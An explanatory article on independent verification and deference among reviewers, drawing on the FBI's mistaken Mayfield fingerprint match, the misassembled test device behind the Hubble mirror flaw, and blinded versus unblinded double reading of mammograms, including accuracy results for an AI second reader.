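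John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience who was working for the laboratory on contract, verified the match on 19 March. Wieners then reviewed the two men's results and agreed. Two other colleagues looked at the prints informally. One found the comparison too difficult to finish in the time he had. The other noticed clear details in the upper left of the latent print that Mayfield's print lacked, but he too was short of time and gave the prints back. He thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. On 20 March another unit chief did a "peer review" of the report's format and required contents, but not of the match itself.

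The Spanish National Police reported on 13 April that their own comparison was negative. Two days later the FBI laboratory told the bureau's counterterrorism staff that it was "absolutely confident". Wieners flew to Madrid for a meeting on 21 April, where a Spanish examiner described eight points of similarity and several differences, including the upper left area. Wieners left expecting the Spanish to change their minds, though Spanish officials later denied that any of them had agreed with him. The director of the Spanish laboratory had three teams look again. By about 5 May they had found seven features that seemed to match Mayfield, along with differences they could not reconcile.

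The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, fearing that press reports were about to reveal the investigation. The Spanish director said he told the FBI's representative in Madrid about the teams' findings on 11 or 12 May, but the representative denied hearing of them before 19 May. On 19 May, Kenneth Moses, the court-appointed fingerprint expert, testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that they had matched the print to the right middle finger of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield to home detention on 20 May, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

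The table shows what each examiner knew before starting.

| Examiner | Knew beforehand | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Green | That the print came from the bombing investigation; the candidates' names were not on the list | Mayfield |
| Massey | That an FBI colleague had declared a match | Mayfield |
| Wieners | Green's and Massey's conclusions | Mayfield |
| Moses | That the FBI had declared a match | Mayfield |
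| Spanish examiners | That the FBI had declared a match, and that the other suspects were local Moroccans | Not Mayfield |

The Spanish examiners got it right even though they, like the other later examiners, were not blinded, so a primed reviewer can still disagree. They belonged to a different organisation and had a reason to be sceptical, since an American lawyer did not fit with what they knew of the other suspects. Their knowledge of the case may also have helped them towards the right answer, just as other knowledge may have pushed the Americans towards the wrong one.

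### What caused the error

Deference cannot explain how the error began, because Green had no earlier match to defer to. The Inspector General lists six major causes, the first being that the two men's fingerprints really were alike. Ten of the features that Green used to identify Mayfield later helped other FBI examiners identify Daoud. These features matched between the two men's prints in position, direction and the number of ridges between them. The Inspector General found no systematic study of how rare this is, but published examples of similar prints from different people had shown no more than eight or nine such features. Moses later said that eight had been enough to move him towards agreeing with the FBI.

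The computer search made such a coincidence much more likely. Suppose that one finger in 100 million resembles the Madrid print this closely by chance (the figure is invented). If a detective compares the print with the ten fingers of a suspect found by other means, the chance that one of them resembles it this closely is about 1 in 10 million. A search of 47 million people, or roughly 470 million fingers, would find four or five such fingers on average. The computer ranks prints by resemblance, so it would put these misleading ones near the top of its list.

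Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistaken identifications, told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 of them and that all but one had started with a computer search. This suggests that a match from a database needs more scrutiny than the same match to someone already under suspicion, though it doesn't give an error rate for searches, because nobody counted the correct matches they had produced. A verifier who receives only the chosen pair of prints is relying on the same search as the lead examiner, even without knowing the lead examiner's conclusion.

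The second cause was circular reasoning. Once Green had seen the real similarities, he began to find features in the latent print because Mayfield's print had them. He charted 15 points of agreement, but five of these did not exist on Daoud's finger. Before he saw Mayfield's print, Green had marked seven features for the computer, and none of the five nonexistent points was among them. After seeing it, he changed the type or position of five of the seven features, although his original reading had been correct for four of those he changed. He had the type right for only three of the ten real points.

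The next three causes also concern how the examiners weighed the evidence. They relied on tiny details such as pores, none of which turned out to match Daoud's prints. Wieners found one pair of dots "very persuasive", but it was missing from another print of the same Mayfield finger taken the same day. The examiners also gave too much weight to points whose type they could not make out, and they explained away too many differences. Wieners said the upper left of the latent print gave him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's theory that it came from a separate touch, perhaps by someone else. Each explanation was plausible alone, but the Inspector General concluded that together they required too many coincidences.

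The sixth cause was the laboratory's response to the Spanish finding. Green and Wieners both looked again without first finding out why the Spanish disagreed. Wieners searched all ten of Mayfield's fingers for something that would fit the upper left of the print, which was a way to preserve the match rather than test it. The Inspector General wrote that the laboratory should have learned the full basis of the disagreement and given the prints to a new examiner who had not committed to an answer. The Inspector General blamed the failure to do either on overconfidence in the skill of the FBI's examiners.

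By April the examiners also knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist, which they had not known when they made the match. Wieners admitted that if the print had seemed to belong to somebody like the "Maytag Repairman", a character from American television advertisements, the laboratory might have been more sceptical and caught the error. The Inspector General thought these facts probably contributed to the failure to reconsider the match, but that the similarity of the prints and the overconfidence mattered more.

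### Did the verification fail?

The FBI had asked seven outside experts to review the case in June 2004, and several of them said that knowledge of Green's conclusion had tainted the verification. But the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had contributed to the error. Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes, since the rules did not require any. But he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, and he did not depend on Green for work or promotion. Colleagues said he would not have let another examiner's conclusion influence him.

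The Inspector General also gave weight to Moses's agreement, because Moses was under no pressure to support a colleague. His agreement makes loyalty among FBI colleagues a less likely explanation, but Moses knew that the FBI was certain of its conclusion and may have been influenced by that. His name came from a list of three experts whom the FBI laboratory had recommended to Mayfield's lawyers. He received the images on 18 May and testified the next morning.

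Wieners is the clearest case of deference. He told the Inspector General that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review and that he had not carried out the full procedure. But he was not the official verifier, so his admission is weak evidence of how Massey reached his conclusion.

The laboratory's examiners said that verifiers hardly ever declined to confirm a match. Wieners had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier since becoming a unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The Inspector General noted that this could mean either that the first examiners were careful or that verification was a weak check.

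Even a blinded verifier might have made the same mistake. Hiding Green's conclusion would have removed the influence of his authority, but the verifier would still have received the same two unusually similar prints and could have reasoned backwards from Mayfield's, as Green did. Preventing this circular reasoning requires a different kind of blinding, in which the examiner records the features of the latent print before seeing any suspect's print. The Inspector General's assessment of the laboratory's responses recommends keeping such a record where feasible, so that features an examiner finds only after seeing the suspect's print count for less.

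None of the examiners had broken a written rule. The 11 pages of standards that governed their work did not mention circular reasoning or require examiners to record the differences they saw.

### Experiments on examiners' judgement

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron used the Mayfield case to test whether context could change an expert's mind. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. Without revealing this, the researchers said that the pair was the one the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield, and asked the examiners to ignore that and judge the prints for themselves. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one gave the same answer as before.

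Each examiner's decision was compared with their own earlier one, so differences in skill between people cannot explain the result. But there were only five examiners, and some might have changed their minds without the story, since examiners do not always reach the same decision twice. The story was also unusually strong and pushed them away from a match. The experiment did not test whether a colleague's approval can lead an expert into a false match, which was the question about Massey.

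Glenn Langenburg, Christophe Champod and Pat Wertheim came closer to answering that question in 2009, in *Testing for potential contextual bias effects during the verification stage of the ACE-V methodology*. They asked experts and novices to act as verifiers and gave all but a control group information about an earlier conclusion. The information made the experts more cautious. They gave fewer definite answers than the control group and made fewer errors. The novices were more likely to adopt a wrong answer that had been suggested to them.

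This is evidence against the idea that experts simply copy what they are told. However, the experts knew they were in a study, and a verifier who suspects a trap may be more careful than one who receives yet another routine match from a trusted colleague. Neither experiment establishes how much verifiers defer in ordinary casework.

A more recent finding comes from firearms examiners, who compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes the only empirical study of verification in that field, which used real European casework. The odds of the second examiner disagreeing were five times higher when that examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. For example, if informed verifiers disagreed in 2% of cases, blinded ones would disagree in about 9%. The difference was larger when the first examiner had the higher professional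 status, as we would expect if informed verifiers were deferring. The study cannot show how many of the extra disagreements were corrections and how many were new mistakes, because nobody knows the true answer in casework.

### What a blinded examiner would catch

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Bradford Ulery and colleagues tested 169 examiners on prints of known origin. Each examiner compared about 100 pairs drawn from a pool of 744. Five examiners declared a total of six false matches, or 0.1% of the comparisons between prints from different people. Examiners missed matches far more often, wrongly excluding 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same finger, and 85% of examiners did so at least once.

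No two examiners made the same false match. The researchers therefore reported that independent examination by other participants, which they treated as equivalent to blind verification, would have caught all six false matches. The study included no actual verification, so they inferred this by comparing different examiners' answers to the same pairs. Six errors are too few to show that examiners' false matches are usually independent.

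There is evidence that separate reviewers' errors are sometimes not independent. Jonathan Koehler and Shiquan Liu, in *Fingerprint error rate on close non-matches* (2021), report a compulsory proficiency test that included two pairs of very similar prints from different people. Of the agencies that gave a definite answer, 17 of 107 wrongly declared a match on the first pair and 27 of 96 did so on the second. If a laboratory made this error on a pair like the second, another laboratory would have a substantial chance of making it too, even with no contact between them. The errors are correlated because the prints are difficult to tell apart, as the Madrid print was.

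The estimate for missed matches is better. It comes from a follow-up in which some of the 2011 participants repeated part of the test months later. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that a blinded second examiner would disagree with 81% of the first examiner's missed matches and repeat the other 19%. The examiners in the retest had missed 8.8% of true matches the first time, so a second examiner would be about twice as likely as usual to miss a match that the first had missed. In the scheme from nuclear safety analysis, a conditional miss rate of 19% falls between low dependence (13%) and moderate dependence (22%).

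The examiners repeated about 30% of their own missed matches, whereas a different examiner would be expected to miss 19% of them. So a second look by the same person after several months would catch many of these errors, but a different person would catch more. The researchers attribute part of this gap to differences in skill. A few examiners made a disproportionate share of the errors, so a randomly chosen colleague would probably be more skilled than the person who made the mistake.

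### Blind verification in practice

In a blind verification, the second examiner receives the two prints without the first examiner's conclusion, notes or markings, then repeats the analysis, comparison and evaluation steps of ACE-V. Any disagreement goes to a further review.

The FBI's seven outside experts and the Inspector General recommended blind verification, but non-blind checks have continued in forensic laboratories. In a 2023 proficiency test for firearms examiners, one participant who had declared a false match wrote that a colleague had verified it "independently, but not blinded", and that the colleague had agreed without further discussion. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* calls this kind of verification worse than ineffective when it gives the impression that two examiners reached the same conclusion separately.

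The main drawback of blind verification is the time it takes examiners, because the verifier cannot just check the points a colleague has charted. Someone also has to prepare a clean copy of the case and keep the two examiners from discussing it, which is harder in a small laboratory. The records that make the first analysis useful take time too. The Inspector General warned that the FBI could not introduce its new documentation rules without considerably more staff or fewer cases, and that recording every analysis could be wasteful because most computer searches do not end in a match.

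Hiding the first examiner's conclusion may achieve little if the laboratory verifies only matches, because the verifier then knows the expected answer as soon as the request arrives. The FBI's rule in 2004 required verification of every match, so removing Green's name and notes from the prints would not alone have made Massey's check blind.

One answer is to send verifiers some exclusions and inconclusive results as well. Suppose a laboratory declares 100 matches a month and has a second examiner check all of them. If it mixes in 100 other results, the verifier can no longer tell from the request which answer the first examiner gave, but the number of verifications doubles. Adding only 25 would take less work, but four out of five requests would still be matches, and a verifier who knew this would still expect a match.

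Besides serving as decoys, the extra checks can find missed matches, which are the most common errors in the accuracy studies. A study of palm prints, summarised in the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019*, found a false match rate of 0.7% and a missed match rate of 9.5% among 226 examiners. A second examiner could catch most missed matches, but only if the laboratory also sends exclusions for verification.

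## The Hubble mirror and the tests that were set aside

In 1981 the Perkin-Elmer Corporation of Connecticut finished polishing the main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope into the wrong shape. Two of its test devices had shown the error, but the staff in charge trusted a third device, the one that had caused the error, much as a fingerprint examiner may accept a match out of respect for the colleague who declared it.

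NASA launched the Hubble telescope on 24 April 1990 and announced two months later that it would not focus properly. A board of investigation under Lew Allen, the director of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, interviewed the people involved and measured the original test equipment, which had stood unused since 1982. Allen, Angel and colleagues (1990) report in *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* that the error in the mirror was ten times the specified tolerance. The telescope should have gathered 70% of a star's light into a circle with a radius of 0.1 arcseconds, but it spread that light over a circle seven times as wide.

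### How opticians test a mirror while polishing it

Hubble's main mirror is a shallow glass bowl 2.4 metres across. Opticians shape such a mirror by polishing away a little glass, testing the surface and polishing again wherever it is still too high. A mirror shaped like part of a sphere is easy to make and test, but it blurs every star because it focuses light from its edge closer to the glass than light from its middle. This fault is called spherical aberration. Hubble's design avoids it by flattening the surface slightly towards the edge, but this shape is much harder to test.

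To test the mirror, opticians put a set of lenses or mirrors called a null corrector between it and an interferometer. The null corrector reshapes the light so that a correct mirror gives the same result as a spherical one. The interferometer combines the light returning from the mirror with a reference beam to produce dark and bright stripes, called fringes. If the mirror is right, the fringes are straight and evenly spaced. If a fringe bends by one full spacing, the surface height is off by half a wavelength, about 316 nanometres with the laser used for Hubble. The error figures below are root-mean-square averages over the whole mirror and give the distortion of the reflected light in wavelengths, or "waves".

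The null corrector is in effect a template. If it has a fault, a correct mirror will produce curved fringes, and the opticians will polish the mirror until the fringes are straight, which transfers the fault to the glass. In February 1982 the finished mirror matched its template to within 0.014 wave, which was better than the contract required, but the template was wrong by about 0.4 wave. Any number of opticians could have repeated the test separately and got the same excellent result, because they would all have used the same device.

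### A lens 1.3 millimetres out of place

Perkin-Elmer's main device was a reflective null corrector, made of two mirrors and a small lens. The company had built it for a 1.5-metre demonstration mirror and adapted it for Hubble by fitting a new lens and changing the distances between the parts. Those distances had to be correct to 10 micrometres.

Staff set them with metering rods of known length, made of a metal that hardly expands when it warms. They bounced a focused beam of light off the polished end of a rod and used the interference pattern to position it. A cap with a small hole in the middle fitted over the end of the rod and kept the beam centred. Some of the cap's non-reflecting coating had broken away beside the hole. The operator apparently focused the beam on this bare patch instead of the end of the rod, and so set the lens about 1.3 mm too far from the lower mirror, 130 times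 the permitted error. The board reconstructed the mistake from the equipment because the original records were missing. When it tried the procedure in 1990, it found the mistake easy to make, "even probable".

There was a sign at the time that the lens was misplaced. The adjusting screws could not move it far enough to meet the wrongly placed rod, so staff inserted spacers to make more room. The poor fit was a good reason to measure again. A NASA representative remembered approving a formal review of the spacers, but nobody could find a record of it.

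Perkin-Elmer had chosen this design partly because staff could recheck its spacings at any time. For Hubble, however, they had lengthened one of the rods, and it no longer fitted into the assembled device. A two-piece rod would have solved the problem, but nobody made one, and nobody measured the spacing again until the board did.

### The tests that showed the error

The first warning came from an inverse null corrector, a device that mimicked the reflection from a perfect mirror. Technicians swung it under the main device at the beginning and end of each test session to check the alignment. The fringes should have been straight if both devices were right, but they were curved every time, and no adjustment straightened them. Staff blamed spacing errors inside the inverse corrector. The board did find a small error in the inverse corrector's design, but it accounted for only a small part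 of the curvature.

George Rodney, the board's member for safety and quality, wrote a companion report on quality assurance, *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*. He wrote that the engineers had apparently meant the inverse corrector to help calibrate the main device, but staff used it only to monitor alignment. The designer of both devices told the board that he had never been in the test tower to see the main one in use.

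The second warning came from a refractive null corrector, an older type of device made of two lenses. Opticians had used it during the early polishing, and they used it again in May 1981 to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror. The main device could not make this measurement because its mirrors had holes in the middle. Only the innermost fringes mattered, and the procedure was to disregard the others, which were visibly curved. Staff also believed that the refractive corrector contained errors. When several people analysed a photograph of the 1981 fringes in 1990, they found spherical aberration of 0.4 wave.

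Staff had other chances to find the error. When the half-finished mirror moved from Perkin-Elmer's Wilton plant to Danbury for final polishing, opticians compared fringe patterns from the refractive and reflective correctors and could have noticed that they disagreed. The records of this comparison are too poor to show what anyone saw. Later, staff tested the assembled telescope using a small part of its aperture. Careful analysis might have revealed the error, but the telescope was lying on its side and gravity distorted the mirror, so they checked only where the light came to a focus.

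NASA had also paid Eastman Kodak to make a spare mirror, which Kodak tested with both a refractive and a reflective null corrector, neither built to Perkin-Elmer's design. The board had every reason to believe the spare was the right shape. Measuring either company's mirror with the other's equipment would have exposed the fault, but the two firms were competitors and exchanged little technical information.

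### Why a coarse test can overrule a precise one

Perkin-Elmer had concluded that only the reflective corrector could measure the mirror to 0.01 wave, so when other devices disagreed with it, staff assumed the other devices were wrong. That assumption is sensible only when the disagreement is small. A tape measure isn't precise enough to show whether a room is 5.002 or 5.004 metres long. But if a laser gives 5.002 metres and the tape gives 6.5, one of them has a serious fault, and the laser's greater precision doesn't show which.

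The table compares the error of 0.4 wave with the accuracy of each device.

| Device | Accuracy, in waves | The 0.4-wave error as a multiple of this |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective corrector | 0.01 (claimed at the time) | 40 |
| Refractive corrector | 0.02 (as analysed in 1990) | 20 |
| Inverse corrector | 0.14 (as analysed in 1990) | about 3 |

If the reflective and refractive correctors had both worked as specified, their readings would typically have differed by about 0.022 wave, the square root of 0.01² + 0.02². The actual difference was 18 times as large. The inverse corrector was too coarse to certify the mirror, but it was accurate enough to detect an error this large.

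Staff in 1981 did not have the accuracy figures from 1990, and they had some reason to suspect the other two devices. But the reflective corrector's claimed accuracy of 0.01 wave applied only if it had been assembled correctly. The dispute was about the chance of an assembly mistake, which Allen and colleagues call a gross error, and the accuracy figure did not measure that chance.

The staff should also have considered the two warnings together. Suppose, using invented figures, that the main device had a 1 in 100 chance of a large fault and each of the other two had a 1 in 10 chance. The probability that the main device was sound and both of the others were faulty would be 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1 in 100. A fault in the main device would be about equally likely, and would explain both disagreements. So even someone who thought each of the other devices was ten times as likely to be faulty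 should have given the main device only an even chance of being right. The two disagreements also matched in size and direction, which would be unlikely if they came from unrelated faults. Nobody noticed the match in 1981 because nobody had calculated how much aberration the curved fringes represented.

Staff could have found the faulty device by using the inverse corrector with the refractive one. Straight fringes would have meant that those two agreed and that the main device did not match them. Rodney explains that staff never tried this because the inverse corrector was attached to the base of the main device. Optical consultants hired for the investigation concluded that such cross-checks would have shown discrepancies "too large to ignore".

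Later telescope makers did test the template itself. *The 2.5 m Telescope of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* describes how that telescope's builders checked their null corrector with a computer-generated hologram.

### One test, few outsiders and little money

Perkin-Elmer's proposal stated that only the reflective corrector would be used to judge the mirror's final shape, and NASA accepted this. Allen and colleagues thought the plan itself should have alerted both organisations to the danger of a simple mistake. Some of the optical scientists knew that other telescopes of this type had suffered from spherical aberration. Yet nobody planned an independent measurement of the mirror, and after the corrector was first assembled, nobody independently checked its spacings.

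NASA had a reasonable case against testing the whole telescope at full accuracy. The test could have required two more mirrors at least as large as Hubble's own, at about the cost of the telescope's optical assembly. But managers made the same mistake as the staff who dismissed the refractive corrector. The managers believed that a less accurate test would be pointless, so they also skipped cheap tests that would have caught an error of this size.

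In May 1981, the same month the refractive corrector indicated a problem, an internal audit team at Perkin-Elmer recommended testing the mirror by another method to find "some gross error such as an incorrect null corrector". The team also suggested a simple check of the assembled telescope with a flat mirror about 30 centimetres across. Rodney found no record of how managers dealt with the recommendation, and no such tests took place.

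By then, the first stage of work on the mirror had taken 86 weeks instead of 50, the estimated cost of Perkin-Elmer's contract had risen several-fold, and NASA faced possible cancellation of the programme. After the polishing ended, managers saved money by abandoning the final review of the data and reassigning the team. The board thought these pressures had discouraged independent tests and distracted managers. But these pressures don't fully explain the error, because two of the warnings came from tests that staff had already carried out.

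The people best able to interpret those warnings did not see them. Perkin-Elmer's leading optical designers had worked on the equipment, but a separate Optical Operations Division made the mirror behind what the board called "closed" doors. The conflicting results deeply worried some of the division's staff, whose concerns reached the head of measurement and the division manager but apparently went no further. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Builder to Share Blame in Final Report on Hubble Flaws* quotes board member John Mangus as saying that the management climate had discouraged engineers from raising problems.

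Rodney suggests that confidence in the main device may also have come from a small team whose members trusted one another completely. But the device's reputation for precision gave them a reason to reject particular measurements.

### What a reviewer of the paperwork could have found

A reviewer who saw only the mirror's final test would have found nothing wrong, because the fringes were straight and recalculating the error would have given the same tiny figure. Midway through the work, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the project, assessed one set of fringe patterns themselves, and their results appeared to confirm Perkin-Elmer's methods. If those patterns came from the main test device, as seems likely, the engineers could have checked the calculations but not whether the device itself was accurate.

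The record of the lens spacing would probably have looked sound too. It would have shown the correct rod and a careful measurement, because the operator did not know the light was reflecting from the cap. Finding this mistake required another measurement or a close look at the cap.

By asking for the main device's certificate, a reviewer could still have discovered that little paperwork supported its reputation. Perkin-Elmer's engineers called this device "certified" and the other two "uncertified", but they never defined the terms, and the board found no document certifying the main device. Rodney also found no evidence that any quality inspector had watched its final assembly, although inspectors had watched and signed for the assembly of the distrusted refractive corrector.

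Comparing the fringe patterns from different devices would have revealed more, but only to someone who understood optics. The test procedures generally did not state what a good result should look like, and the quality staff had not trained to judge one. A single NASA quality representative covered round-the-clock work at two sites, and his superior told him to leave optical measurement to Marshall's engineers. Perkin-Elmer's own quality staff did not know that the company was assembling the main device until the device left a locked laboratory. They also reported to the project manager, who was responsible for the schedule.

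In April 1981, a representative of the government's contract inspection service noted that the procedure for testing the mirror's vertex, the central point of its surface, did not require quality staff to take part in collecting or reviewing the data. He reported this to his NASA counterpart. In May, the refractive corrector measured the curvature at the vertex.

Allen and colleagues say that rigorous use of the quality plan would probably have prevented the error. This seems right for the parts of the plan that called for technical validation of the test equipment, but more signatures from people who could not interpret the fringes would have added little.

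### The stars as an independent test

The telescope's first images allowed NASA to test the optics without a null corrector. Controllers moved the secondary mirror back and forth and then tilted it, but the stars stayed blurred. Both cameras and separate sensors that measured the incoming light showed the same distortion. Computer simulations reproduced the images when they assumed an optical error equivalent to 0.43 wave in the units used on the ground. A badly shaped secondary mirror would also have smeared stars away from the centre of the view into comet shapes. The images showed little of this, so the main mirror had to be at fault.

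The board then traced the error to the test equipment. It measured the position of the lens once with light and once with a rod, and both methods showed that the lens was 1.3 mm out of place. It also put the inverse corrector back under the main device. The resulting fringes matched a set from June 1982 that the investigators had found in an employee's notebook, so the device had not shifted since then.

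Opticians describe the shape of such a mirror with the conic constant, which is 0 for a sphere and −1 for a parabola. Hubble's should have been −1.0023. The board calculated from the ground equipment that it was actually −1.0132. Lallo (2012), in *Experience with the Hubble Space Telescope*, gives −1.0144, based on star images, as the upper end of the estimates. The two results differ by only about a tenth of the error they were measuring. Burrows (1991), in *Hubble Space Telescope optics*, settled on −1.0139 for the design of the corrective optics and found this consistent with four major independent methods.

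The repair could have repeated the original mistake if engineers had tested the new optics only against their own template. An independent panel advised NASA to build a simulator with the same aberration as Hubble and test the replacement instruments on it before launch. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that federal investigators had found NASA's testing still fragmented and poorly supervised, with problems affecting even the camera meant to correct for Hubble's flawed mirror.

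In December 1993 astronauts installed that camera, which had built-in corrective mirrors. They also replaced one of the original instruments with a device called COSTAR, whose small mirrors corrected the light for three others. If the diagnosis had been wrong, the new optics would have left the stars blurred. According to Lallo, the remaining error was 1/21 of a wave, and the telescope produced images as sharp as its designers had intended.

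## Two readers for one mammogram, and AI as the second

Breast screening provides much better data than Hubble on how often a second check changes a decision, because Hubble had only one main mirror. In England, two people examine every woman's mammograms, a database records each person's decision, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that both missed.

### From two readings to one decision

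A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. The National Health Service (NHS) invites women between 50 and 70 to screening every three years and normally takes two images of each breast. Two readers, who may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers, look for signs of cancer. Each decides whether the centre should recall the woman for further tests or leave her until the next routine screening.

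If the readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel reviews it and decides. If both readers recommend recalling the woman, many centres bring her back without further discussion, while others arbitrate these cases too, to reduce recalls.

About four in five women whom English centres recall do not have cancer, so a second reader who finds more tumours by recalling many more women is not obviously an improvement. Researchers therefore track several measures. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall. Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer. An interval cancer is one that is diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next screening is due.

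Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, measured what a blinded second reader adds. They studied 99,013 screenings in the southern Netherlands, where the programme recalled any woman either radiologist flagged. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers found another 82, and also recalled 530 women who did not have cancer.

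In the published counts, the first readers missed 250 of the 866 cancers found within about two years, or 29%. The second readers missed 168 of those 250, a conditional miss rate of 67%. Deference can't explain the higher rate, because the second readers did not know what the first had decided. Some of the 168 tumours were probably invisible at the time of screening, and others were hard for anyone to spot, like the harder drug errors in the nursing trial.

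Finding the 82 extra cancers may also have helped patients less than finding the same number of typical cancers would. Of the invasive tumours among them, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first readers found. Low-grade tumours tend to grow slowly, and some would never have harmed the woman.

### When the second reader can see the first result

English breast screening centres differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used this difference to examine whether second readers deferred to first readers. The study covered mammograms from 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. For 34.2% of the women, the software blinded the second reader by showing only "Entered" in place of the first reader's decision. Second readers could still have looked in the paper notes,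 but few would have had the time.

| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader disagreed with a recall | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| Second reader recalled a woman whom the first had not (first screenings, modelled) | 2.33% | 2.32% |
| First reader's recall rate | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Recall rate after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.1% | 20.6% |
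| Women with a cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.86% |

When the first reader recalled a woman, second readers who could see that decision disagreed less often than those who could not. If blinding caused the whole difference, seeing the first decision prevented about one in seven disagreements. That is close to "moderate dependence" in nuclear safety analysis, although the formula there covers only missed errors, while these figures include every recall, right or wrong.

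When the first reader did not recall the woman, blinding made almost no difference. This may be because readers clear about 95% of mammograms, so the second reader expects an all-clear anyway. A recall is unusual, and rejecting it may feel like taking responsibility for a missed cancer.

At a centre that arbitrates only disagreements, a second reader who agrees with a mistaken recall keeps it from reaching arbitration. Suppose the first reader recalls a woman because of a harmless shadow. If a blinded second reader clears the images, the case goes to arbitration, where a third person may recognise the shadow and spare her the tests. An unblinded second reader who goes along with the recall sends her straight to the clinic. In the unblinded group, first readers recalled 39,407 women. If blinding would have raised disagreement over these recalls from 33.0% to 38.6%, about 2,200 more of the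 women would have had their images arbitrated.

Recalls after arbitration were lower with blinding, and a larger share of the recalled women had cancer. Detection was about the same, with the estimated odds of finding a cancer 3% higher with blinding (plausible range 3% lower to 9% higher). Sensitivity over three years was also about the same, at 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without.

The fall in recalls is hard to attribute to blinding, though, because the first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though they made their decisions first. Their recall rate was about 5% lower in relative terms, and so was the rate after arbitration. On the raw figures, whatever made the first readers recall fewer women could account for the whole effect. The centres that used blinding may have had more experienced staff or served different women, or first readers may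 decide differently when they know that a colleague will see their answer.

Cooper and colleagues tried to allow for this by adjusting statistically for differences between centres and readers, and blinding was still associated with fewer recalls. The same was true in an analysis of 179,573 women at the six centres that used both methods. But the readers at those centres chose when to use blinding, so that comparison was not randomised either.

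The evidence that second readers defer to first readers is stronger than the evidence of benefit. Second readers agreed with first readers less often at centres with blinding, and in the study of firearms examiners, hiding the first result was also associated with more disagreement. If first readers at those centres had recalled only the clearer cases, their second readers should have agreed with them more often.

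### Dutch and Scottish evidence

Deference has different consequences where there is no arbitration. Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) in a programme that recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. Sensitivity was 83% with blinded second readers and 76% with unblinded ones. Interval cancers were less common with blinding, at 1.5 per 1,000 screenings rather than 2.1. With blinding, the programme also recalled more women (3.3% rather than 2.9%), including more without cancer.

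Under the Dutch rule, copying the first reader's decision can affect the outcome only when that decision is an all-clear, because a woman whom the first reader recalls comes back anyway. The gap in sensitivity therefore suggests that unblinded Dutch readers let through some cancers that they would have flagged on their own. The English data do not show this kind of deference. The difference in rules might explain this, because a Dutch reader who objected to an all-clear was overruling a colleague, while an English reader who does so is asking for another look.

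The Dutch team later had a third reader settle the disputed cases retrospectively, to simulate arbitration. In this simulation, blinding gave a slightly lower recall rate (2.2% instead of 2.3%) and a higher positive predictive value (31.2% instead of 27.5%), much as in England.

de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, looked for deference to experience. They analysed 83,265 screenings by 11 readers in north-east Scotland, where the second reader started out blinded but could choose to see the first reader's decision and identity. The two agreed more often when the first reader was the more experienced one, and less often when the second was. If experienced readers simply agreed more with everyone, the order of reading would not have mattered. Nobody recorded which second readers had looked at the first decision, however,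 so the link with deference remains an inference.

Pairs that agreed more did not detect measurably fewer cancers. This is weak reassurance, because the 81 pairs of readers had only about nine cancers each (712 in total), and the researchers had no data on interval cancers. Pairs that agreed more also sent fewer cases to arbitration, which a manager could easily mistake for efficiency. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, a pair that scored 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair that scored 0.4.

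### AI in the second reader's place

An AI system that analyses only the images cannot defer to the first reader. Google developed such a system for programmes with double reading, and Google staff took part in two NHS studies published in *Nature Cancer* in March 2026.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the AI alone on past mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services. Only one of these services had blinded its second readers. They counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening. Many of these were hard or impossible to see at the original screening, so the sensitivity figures look low for both people and AI.

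The AI flagged 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. If the AI had replaced the second human, the pair's readings before arbitration would have caught 231 cancers that the two humans had missed, and missed 40 that they had found.

The AI also flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers, a result that features prominently in Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*. It marked the correct breast in 88.0% of those flagged cancers, but the precise lesion in only 58.1%. In the other 41.9%, an arbitrator who examined the marked spot would not have been looking at the cancer.

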